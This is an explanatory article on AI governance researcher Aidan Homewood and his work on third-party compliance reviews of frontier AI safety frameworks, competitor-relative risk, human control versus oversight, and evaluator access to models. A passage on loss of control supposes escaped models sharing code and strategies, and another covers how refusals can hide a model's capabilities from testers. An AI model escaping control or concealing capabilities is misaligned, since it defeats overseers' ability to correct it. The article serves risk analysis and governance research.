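# Aidan Homewood: career and research on frontier AI risk management

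## Career, position and collaborators

Aidan Homewood researches AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. He focuses on managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2025, and its *Aidan Homewood* profile page lists two particular interests. One is safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. The other is external assurance, which is evidence from an independent third party that a company's claims are true or its practices sound. Homewood led a May 2025 paper on checking whether companies follow their frameworks. He also co-wrote an October 2025 brief on judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models and a January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI companies.

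GovAI is a non-profit research organisation, about ten years old, with a parent body in the United States and a subsidiary in England. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), executive director Ben Garfinkel describes the mission as helping decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI, partly by publishing analysis and partly by training people for jobs in the field. In 2025, 74 people took its three-month fellowship, and its research staff grew from 11 to 17. GovAI also set up a Risk Management Team under Jonas Freund that year. GovAI counts the work on compliance and on competitors' models as part of its risk management research.

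GovAI is also close to the companies it studies, which is relevant to its researchers' proposals about who should check on those companies. Garfinkel reports that AI companies writing their safety policies are increasingly asking for expert input, as are governments. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, is now a senior director at Google DeepMind.

### What a safety framework contains, and why outsiders cannot see it working

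A company writing a safety framework starts by naming the risks it considers severe enough to plan for. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones as chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. For each risk, the company then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger protections. A threshold for biological weapons might be the point at which a model could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. The company tests its models during development to see how close they are to each threshold.

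The protections are called mitigations. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, make misuse harder. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. Decision rules connect the thresholds to the mitigations. If a model crosses a threshold before the matching mitigations are ready, the company holds back the release or stops developing the model further until they are.

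By May 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frameworks are also central to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises companies made in 2024, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Anyone can read a company's published framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder because nearly every step happens in private. Staff test a model that nobody outside has used and judge whether the results cross the threshold. The company also has good reason to keep its security details secret. Outsiders see the release and perhaps the company's report on its own tests.

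Homewood and colleagues describe this as an information asymmetry between the people who carry out the framework and essentially everyone else. Even inside the company, senior managers, board members and employees on unrelated projects may see little of the work directly, and a board that wants to know whether the safety team met its commitments will often be asking the safety team itself. External assurance is therefore useful to people inside the company too, which helps explain why a company might pay for a review that no law requires.

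### Education and earlier work

Homewood holds a Bachelor of Science in Mathematics from Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. GovAI says that before he joined, he advised New Zealand policymakers on AI policy, held a fellowship at Pivotal Research and co-founded an educational technology startup. It does not date these roles or name the startup or the policymakers.

The startup is probably Archway Education. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Archway Education* page, Homewood founded this tutoring business for high school students in 2023, while he was still studying for his degree, with majors in Biology and Mathematics. By then he had tutored professionally for two years and held a summer research post at the university. He objected that some firms charged more than $100 an hour while most tutoring jobs paid around $26. Archway was to be a social enterprise,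 with paid tutoring and exam coaching supporting free online lessons. It does not match GovAI's description exactly, since the university calls Homewood the founder rather than a co-founder, and "edtech" only loosely fits a tutoring company, although it would fit the online lessons.

The Pivotal fellowship is a short research programme for people early in their careers. Pivotal Research (2024) advertised the first round of 2025 as nine weeks in London working with experienced mentors on AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. It hosted 15 fellows in 2024. GovAI does not give Homewood's cohort, project or mentor.

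GovAI lists Homewood among 11 Research Scholars who joined in 2025, without start dates. He was there by May, when the compliance paper appeared with his GovAI email address, and a paper of 21 January 2026 still lists GovAI in London as his affiliation. He had probably left by late November 2026, when he was not among the staff on GovAI's *Team* page. This would not be unusual, since only three of the 11 scholars from 2025 were still on the staff and a fourth was listed as an adjunct fellow. GovAI also reported a record intake of "year-long visitors" in its annual report, which may well mean the scholars. The *Team* page doesn't give a leaving date or next post for Homewood.

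### Collaborators

Homewood's three main papers were written with a fairly stable group of collaborators. Noemi Dreksler, a senior research fellow at GovAI, and Jonas Schuett co-wrote all three. Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund and heads the Risk Management Team. Sophie Williams, a GovAI research fellow, and Malcolm Murray, head of research at the non-profit SaferAI, each co-wrote two of the three. So did Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, Michael Chen of the model-testing organisation METR, and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's principal researcher.

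The compliance paper has 14 authors, from GovAI and from Harvard, Cambridge, Oxford and the Institute for Law & AI. One of them, Marta Ziosi, also had a role in the EU code of practice and contributed in a personal capacity. Readers can rarely tell who contributed which idea when a paper has this many authors, but Homewood is the first and corresponding author, which is the clearest sign of Homewood's own part.

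### Other publications

Two further papers, both with smaller groups of authors, deal with problems next door to the main work.

Regulators and companies often rely on "human oversight" to keep AI systems safe, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that people use the phrase for two different activities, control and oversight. They define control as operational, meaning that a person or mechanism acts before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it serves to find failures, repair the damage or give people an incentive to avoid the next failure. Under this definition, red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weak points, is oversight and does not prevent failures by itself.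 If a tester discovers that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, someone still has to build the control that stops it.

Both activities have preconditions, and much of the paper is about cases where these are not met. Programmed limits work when engineers can specify every situation in which the limits must hold, as they can for a car's fuel injection but not for a general system whose surroundings keep changing. The alternative is for a person to watch and step in, but this person must understand what the system is doing and have time to act. This is hard with language models that edit complicated software. Automated tests can catch some errors, but watching the edits arrive helps little when even the programmers who maintain the code often cannot foresee what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood are especially critical of arrangements in which a human merely approves what the machine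 has already decided. Review after the fact is useful where someone can undo the harm, as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but it is not enough to prevent loss of control of an AI system.

The boundary between the two terms is softer than the definitions suggest. Take a factory line with an inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. If the line is one system and the inspector another, the inspector performs oversight; if they are a single system, the inspector is part of its control. Manheim and Homewood raise this example themselves and treat the choice as a management decision. It does little harm to their practical proposal, which is that anyone claiming to supervise an AI system should write down, for each method:

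- its name, and whether it works before, during or after operation
- the risks it addresses
- what the humans involved do
- the conditions under which it can work, and the ways it can fail
- how and when someone will review it

An inspector who is too tired to notice faults belongs under "ways it can fail", regardless of how management labels the problem. The paper also sketches a maturity model, a scale for grading how well an organisation supervises its systems, which draws on an earlier Microsoft model.

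David Manheim, the lead author, has put the case more sharply than the paper does. In the discussion under *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a post announcing the paper, he wrote that "basically no one" supervises AI sufficiently by the paper's standard, for almost any application. The paper cannot establish that, because it reviews concepts and literature and does not survey companies. It does support Manheim's narrower complaint that if companies do have working oversight, they have not explained how it works. Manheim and Homewood want that explanation to be public or open to outside review, and they cite the compliance paper in support.

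Outside reviewers can only judge what a company lets them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), with Homewood as last author, examines this problem for specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. These evaluators often get only days with a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. Jacob Charnock, then at the research programme ERA Cambridge, has since become a Research Scholar at GovAI.

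A short test of this kind can miss a dangerous ability. If the company's safety filters are switched on, the evaluator may be measuring the filters rather than the model, and a model that refuses to answer can look like one that does not know. Charnock and colleagues describe several remedies. Testing a version of the model without refusals gives a better idea of its upper limits, and reading its written reasoning can help to tell a refusal from real inability. Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, which makes the measurements less noisy. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. More time also helps to avoid the opposite error, because evaluators who can re-run and debug their tests are less likely to overstate a danger.

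The EU code of practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in concrete terms. It does offer three descriptions of what might count, and the paper proposes an access level for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Wording in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
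| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The match with the code is the authors' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They based the levels on existing literature and conversations with experts. Nobody gave several teams different levels of access to the same model and compared their findings, which would be the most direct way to learn how much each increase in access helps.

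Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar problems with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and on-site reading rooms. They add that software can let evaluators examine a model's internals without handing over the weights, although they concede that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale. They argue less convincingly that, because companies already volunteer for outside testing, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. Companies have mostly volunteered for testing with restricted access, which is only weak evidence that they would find white-box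 access worth the risk.

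## Checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outsider checks whether a frontier AI company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues argue for such reviews in their May 2025 paper, which mostly covers how to run one. They distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

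A company can fully comply with a weak framework. Suppose the framework requires one test of dangerous capabilities a year and lets the chief executive release the model whatever the result. The company is compliant if staff run the test and the chief executive signs the form, but a reviewer assessing the framework's adequacy would presumably reject it. Anyone reading a clean compliance result therefore needs to read the framework as well.

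A company can also return to compliance by changing the rule it broke. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of updates to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the October 2024 entry lists a few ways the company had fallen short of the first version. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be right, but it concerns whether the rule is adequate, and a compliance reviewer would only check whether the company met the new deadline.

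Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis on which Homewood gave comments, Williams and Freund report that the company kept its annual third-party compliance review but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. The old commitment had an exception for cases where competitors were not taking similar precautions. Going ahead without adequate mitigations could still have breached the old version, but it may fully comply with the new one as long as Anthropic publishes its reasoning and gets the right approvals.

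Internal reviews and audits are similar checks. In an internal review, a separate team inside the company does the same job. That team may understand the company better and can repeat the review more often, but outsiders have less reason to trust it, so Homewood and colleagues treat internal review as a complement to external review. They use "audit" mainly for checks on legal obligations, such as those the EU's Digital Services Act imposes on certain online platforms. Audits also tend to be more formal and to give more assurance. The paper is about voluntary reviews, although the authors think some of the analysis would also apply to mandatory ones.

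### Why an outside check might help

Homewood and colleagues argue that outsiders, and many insiders, cannot see how a company applies its safety framework. They expect an independent check to improve compliance as well as reveal it. They cite accounting research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

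With these results, a board would no longer depend on the safety team's own account, and customers and governments would have better evidence than the company's word. Competitors might feel less pressure to rush out an untested model if they knew that others were following their own rules. This matters especially if a company bases the risk it accepts on what its competitors do.

The paper is conceptual and draws its evidence from auditing in fields such as finance and cybersecurity. It does not include a review of any company or a comparison of reviewed companies with unreviewed ones. Some of the evidence probably transfers well to AI, since there is no obvious reason why the prospect of an inspection would affect AI researchers less than accountants. It is less clear that reviewers would reach reliable verdicts, because a financial auditor works from established standards that the client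 did not write, whereas an AI company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it at any time.

### Objections

Reviews could leak sensitive information. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights, and badly stored notes on this would be useful to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents induced by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, but the count covers third parties in general, so it gives little idea of how often reviewers are to blame. They also describe the Capital One case, in which, by their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank's stored data.

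They reply that banks and cloud providers, which have some of the highest security needs, routinely let private firms check their security. A company can log every file a reviewer opens and give each member of the review team access to only part of the material. The review may also find security holes that the company can then fix. This answer is fairly strong for documents but weaker for know-how, which reviewers can take with them just as evaluators can.

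Reviews also cost money, both for the reviewer's fee and for staff time. Managers have to negotiate the terms, employees have to give interviews, and lawyers have to check what information the company shares. Companies can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by fixing the easy problems in an internal review beforehand. But some costs are the same however narrow the review is, and the authors concede that smaller AI companies may not be able to afford one.

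A reviewer may also wrongly fail a company, which brings it bad publicity, or wrongly pass it, which gives everybody a false sense of security. The second error is more worrying because reviewers want to keep their clients, and a small reviewing firm may depend on one large client for much of its income. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers also have reputations to protect, and advise companies to avoid reviewers who sell them other services. But the company under review still chooses the reviewer, so this advice helps mainly when the company wants an honest answer.

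Vague commitments may be the hardest problem. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, so it could comply without ever consulting an expert. Homewood and his co-authors would replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the condition that triggers the consultation. They would also have reviewers list every commitment that was too loose to assess. The problem remained at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found that companies tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, which limits what outsiders can assess. Compliance reviews could even make this worse by giving companies a new reason to write promises too vague to break.

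Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a model's release. Another reason for silence is that a review showing the company knew about a possible harm and did nothing could help establish negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest credibly anonymous interviews, whistleblower protections and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which looks riskier. They cite an experiment suggesting that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and a team bonus that depends on a clean review would give employees a reason to hide lapses.

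### Six choices in designing a review

No single kind of firm has all the skills needed for compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds on five criteria, using their own judgement. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) get the top rating for everything except AI expertise, where they get the lowest. Firms that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know frontier AI well but had never run a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour a Big Four firm that brings in specialists as subcontractors. This is in tension with their warning about reviewers who sell other services, because they give paid model evaluations as an example. A company could avoid this by choosing an evaluation firm that it does not otherwise pay.

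The reviewer then needs evidence, which can come from four types of source. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the right processes exist. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish, show whether staff follow those processes in practice. Technical sources, such as system logs and test results, come from the models and the computers they run on. Each additional type gives the reviewer more confidence but also raises more concerns for the company.

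A reviewer can reach a verdict from this material in three ways. The first is to grade each commitment as written in the framework, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to have the company first translate its commitments into controls, meaning specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can test. The third is to use a process maturity framework, which is more elaborate and grades how well developed each process is on a five-level scale. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds, level one means the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, staff follow a fully described process and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At level five, the forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters. Level three is often the target. The authors think the maturity approach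 goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when only one of them separates compliance from noncompliance.

Disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed report with planned fixes. Nuclear plants offer a precedent for minimal disclosure, since they undergo confidential peer reviews and may announce only that a review took place.

If the reviewer finds a breach, the company can carry on anyway or delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it has fixed the problem. It may require itself to comply in every area or only in key areas it named beforehand. The paper leaves a sizeable gap here, because the company could act only on the findings it agrees with.

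A company can commission reviews at fixed intervals or in response to events such as a planned release. Staff tend to follow the rules more carefully when a review is near, which is useful just before a release. The authors nevertheless choose annual reviews even for their most demanding package, because event-based reviews could become a burden for a company with many models. But a safety framework can change several times in a year. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a reviewer covering the twelve months to the end of July 2026 would have had to deal with six versions.

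The authors combine the options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four types |
| Assessment | Grade the framework as written | A few controls for key commitments | An extensive set of controls |
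| Disclosure | Say publicly that a review took place | Publish the overall result; give key stakeholders a summary | Publish a summary; give key stakeholders detailed results |
| Response to a breach | No delay | Delay some actions until compliant in a few key areas | Delay some actions until compliant in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can mix the columns, within limits. An evaluation firm adds little, for example, if the company only lets it see organisation charts.

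### One missing control

Homewood and colleagues illustrate controls with a mock objective, which is to keep a model's safety case accurate after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. It can go out of date if, say, users discover a new way round the model's filters. The example has five controls, and the reviewer marks each one "yes" or "no":

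- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat model every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

The threat model is the company's account of how its AI might cause harm. If the reviewer finds four controls in place but no sign of a threat-model review in the past six months, the reviewer can mark the threat-model review "no" and tell the company exactly what to fix. The reviewer's report could add that, between releases, the company is relying on incidents and user feedback to learn of new threats.

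The reviewer can't conclude that the safety case is wrong, because there may have been no new threats. Five yes answers wouldn't prove it right either, since a bad assumption can go unnoticed in any number of meetings. Whether a quarterly review is frequent enough is again a question of adequacy.

It is also unclear whether one "no" means the company has failed the whole objective. The reviewer notes deviations in the report, but the paper gives no rule for combining them into an overall judgment. A company that has promised to delay a release when it is noncompliant would need to settle this beforehand to avoid arguing about the rule as the launch date approaches.

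The reviewer might not find the gap at all, because the authors suggest testing a random set of controls for each objective. If the reviewer tests three of these five, there is a 40% chance that the missing control is not one of them. Testing all five would be easy here, but a full framework could have hundreds of controls.

### Is the minimalist package worth having?

Under the minimalist package, the reviewer would probably miss the lapsed threat-model reviews. An organisation chart might name the two people who monitor the safety case, but it would not show whether anyone had looked at the threat model since January. Homewood and colleagues accept that structural sources give only limited assurance of actual compliance. They also say that controls may be unsuitable for such a review, because testing them usually requires more detailed information.

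The rest of the package does not make up for this. The company chooses the date, and the authors warn that companies might schedule ad hoc reviews only when the signs look favourable. The company need not publish the result and delays nothing if the result is bad, so it has little incentive to fix what the reviewer finds. The public, hearing that an independent firm has carried out a review, may reasonably imagine something much more thorough, which would create the false sense of security that the authors list among the dangers.

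They defend the package as one of two that leading companies could manage for a first review. It has some value as a rehearsal, since the company learns who should answer the reviewer's questions and how long the work takes, but it is hard to call it assurance. The more ambitious package is the least demanding of the three that does much of what they want from a review. Under it, the reviewer reads process documents and talks to staff, the public learns the overall result, and a serious breach can hold up a release.

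### What became of the early commitments

Anthropic and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to outside compliance reviews by the time the paper appeared.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still commits to commissioning a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check whether Anthropic published its regular report on its models' risks on time, but not whether the report's conclusions were sound. Anthropic has a separate process for inviting outsiders to judge the substance of those reports, as in a review by METR (2026).

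It is less certain whether a compliance review has taken place. Anthropic's log listed no completed review as of 26 May 2026, but the company could have commissioned one privately, because its policy does not commit it to publishing the result. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) briefly mentions an "RSP review with METR" in which Anthropic gave some informal information about the use of its whistleblowing system. This might have been a compliance review, but AIWI does not describe its scope.

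G42 announced in February 2025 that it would undergo "annual external reviews to ensure compliance" and publish a transparency report. A year later, the framework summary on its website still listed annual transparency reports but not the external reviews, perhaps only because it was a summary.

Neither company appears to have published a compliance review by late 2026, and there are few signs that other companies are doing more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on evidence up to early June. It credited Anthropic with "commitments for third-party audits", and recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up some way of auditing its safety framework.

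## Judging a model's risk against competitors' models

By late 2025, several companies' safety frameworks allowed them to weaken their protections if a competitor was less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), examines these rules and the reasoning behind them. Homewood is the third of its five authors. GovAI's policy briefs are short and do not go through formal peer review.

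The brief is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack next year is 2% without a certain model and 3% with it. The absolute risk with the model is 3%, and the marginal risk is one percentage point. Marginal risk is usually easier to assess, because catastrophes are too rare to give much evidence about their absolute probability, but testers can often tell whether a model makes a dangerous task easier.

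The answer depends on the baseline, and Williams and colleagues describe four:

- human performance on the same task
- the state of the world at an earlier date, such as 2023, with the models available then
- the company's own previous model
- a competitor's model

Against a baseline fixed in 2023, a series of small increases in risk will eventually show up as a large one. A baseline set by the company's previous model changes with each new model, but the company controls it. With the fourth baseline, competitors' models, a company's model can look safer because a competitor was careless.

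Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and object only to using competitors as the baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. This comparison is a little unfair when the danger is misuse, because a terrorist whom one chatbot refuses may try another, whereas an airline that skimps on maintenance endangers its own passengers whatever its rivals do. Their biosecurity example is a closer comparison. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, although those laboratories are strictly regulated and AI companies mostly are not.

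### Which companies had such a rule

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitor-relative risk, some much more clearly than others:

| Company | Rule in October 2025 | Reference to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its mitigations if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Explicit |
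| OpenAI | May adjust its mitigations if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Explicit |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Explicit, but mainly about security |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | Implied |
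| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download | Implied |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Possible |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they wanted the rule. Amazon may have been thinking only of a search engine. Read literally, Meta's definition oddly implies that when two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because an attacker could use either one and so neither is essential. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

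The EU code of practice seems to let companies use open models as a comparison when deciding how well to secure their own. It is less clear about whether they may do the same for safety mitigations, such as misuse filters.

### The case for matching a less careful competitor

Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and its filters are poor. A second company with an equally capable model could spend months building better filters, but attackers could still use the first model. The second company would have delayed its release and annoyed some legitimate users without making the world much safer, and the money it spent on filters might have done more good elsewhere.

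Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a longer-term version of the argument, that if a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong mitigations, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

OpenAI's rule, in the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework v2*, has several conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that an adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

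If every company followed the requirement to stay more protective, no company responding to a careless competitor would end up more careless than that competitor, so the responses alone could not keep pushing standards down. The careless company would still determine how far the others could lower their standards. Anthropic's rule at the time had no such requirement, though the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

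### What a company would need to know

Before using one of these rules, a company has to establish that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. This is hard even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can exaggerate or use methods it cannot compare with its own. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot. But a company could treat uncertainty about a competitor's model as a reason to remove protections from its own, even though the same kind of uncertainty led Anthropic to add them.

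The company also has to show that the competitor's mitigations are weaker, which is hard because some mitigations are secret and others leave no obvious trace in a model's answers. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own mitigations. Published compliance reviews would provide some evidence about whether a competitor's mitigation exists, but much less about how well it works.

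A company with several competitors is more likely to make a mistake, because it needs only one whose mitigations look weaker than its own. If it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one competitor's mitigations to be weaker, and the errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of making at least one such error across five competitors. Commercial pressure would presumably make such errors more likely.

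Even with perfect information about the competitor, the company must still show that lowering its own mitigations adds no meaningful risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold:

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know that the competitor's model can help them. If they don't, they may keep using a better-known model, and weaker filters on that one would make a real difference.
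- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to move to the competitor's model easily. This is probably true in most cases, but an open model can require hardware and technical skill that a chatbot does not.
- **No complementarities.** Having two poorly protected models must be no more useful to an attacker than having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

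Open-weight models are the easiest competing models to assess, since a company can download one and try to remove its protections, but they may also be the hardest for an attacker to switch to. That difficulty would mainly deter amateurs. A well-funded group with its own engineers would have little trouble switching, so the companies' argument is stronger for the attackers who are most likely to succeed anyway.

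The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice or helping someone attempt suicide. The victims are ordinary users, who have not sought out the least safe model. If two companies have 50 million users each and the second copies the first's weak mitigations, the number of people exposed doubles. Strict mitigations might have driven the second company's users to the first anyway, but the company would need evidence that people leave in very large numbers.

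### How small risks add up

Loss of control is the hardest case for the companies because it doesn't depend on an attacker choosing between models, so each model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and say a second such model could double the probability.

If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes an event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, just under double the 1% risk from one model. With ten models, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

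These numbers fit both ways Williams and colleagues think standards could erode. In a "race to the bottom", one company drops its mitigations and the others quickly follow to stay competitive. If good mitigations would have removed the risk entirely, the first company creates a 1% risk and the nine that follow raise the total to 9.6%. The "boiling frog" version reaches the same total over years, with each company deciding separately that its own contribution is small.

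Each of them would be right, in a sense, because none adds more than one percentage point. The tenth and last company has the best excuse, because it raises the total risk only from about 8.6% to 9.6%, while the second company doubled it. If a company judges whether an increase is "meaningful" by comparing it with the existing total, the test gets easier to pass the more its competitors have let standards slip.

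The risks may well be correlated, because companies train their models in similar ways. Ten models could share a flaw that causes failures under the same conditions. In the extreme case, all ten would fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one event would stay at 1%. This supports the companies' argument about probability, but the event would involve ten models at once.

One failure could also cause another. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models might exchange code and strategies. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping independently, the chance that both escape is 1 in 10,000. If an escape by either then gives the other a 50% chance of escaping, the chance that both escape rises to about 1 in 100. The chance of at least one escape is still 1.99%, so a company that looked only at that figure would miss the change.

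### The brief's conclusion and what has changed since

Williams and colleagues conclude that comparisons with competitors need more analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts them as best practice, but they do not call for a ban. The brief's evidence could hardly support a stronger conclusion, because it includes no example of a company lowering its mitigations under one of these rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published two months later, raised a similar concern that such comparisons could let companies weaken standards collectively.

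The brief also gives companies a self-interested reason for caution, which is legal liability. A company that recognises a danger, installs a mitigation and later weakens it will struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that a competitor's model would have caused the same harm might not help either. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. In some jurisdictions every mine would be liable, even though no single mine could have prevented the illness by protecting the worker. The brief leaves a full legal analysis to others.

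They presented the brief as the first in a series and said later ones would cover what industry and governments should do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* page listed no sequel in June 2026, and none of the six companies appears to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a follow-up is Williams and Freund's analysis of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed the rule the brief had criticised.

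Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic reversed the rule. It used to start from strong mitigations and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now promises more modest mitigations whatever others do, and will go further if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are also careful. In version 3.4, the promises to delay development if necessary apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also promises that if a competitor has a better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay development to do so.

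This shifts the burden of proof. Under the old rule, a company that could not tell how careful its competitors were had no good reason to lower its mitigations. Now Anthropic's stricter promises take effect only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

As a check, Anthropic must now explain how its models and mitigations compare with competitors' if it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Williams and Freund prefer the new arrangement on balance, partly because the old rule would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its marginal risk small when it wasn't. But they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

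The future of OpenAI's rule is uncertain. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document by August. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards.

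Competition can also raise standards, according to Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" but accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is also very real.

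On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A few days later, it was too early to tell whether its competitors would follow its example or try to win its customers.

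## From compliance reviews to frontier AI audits

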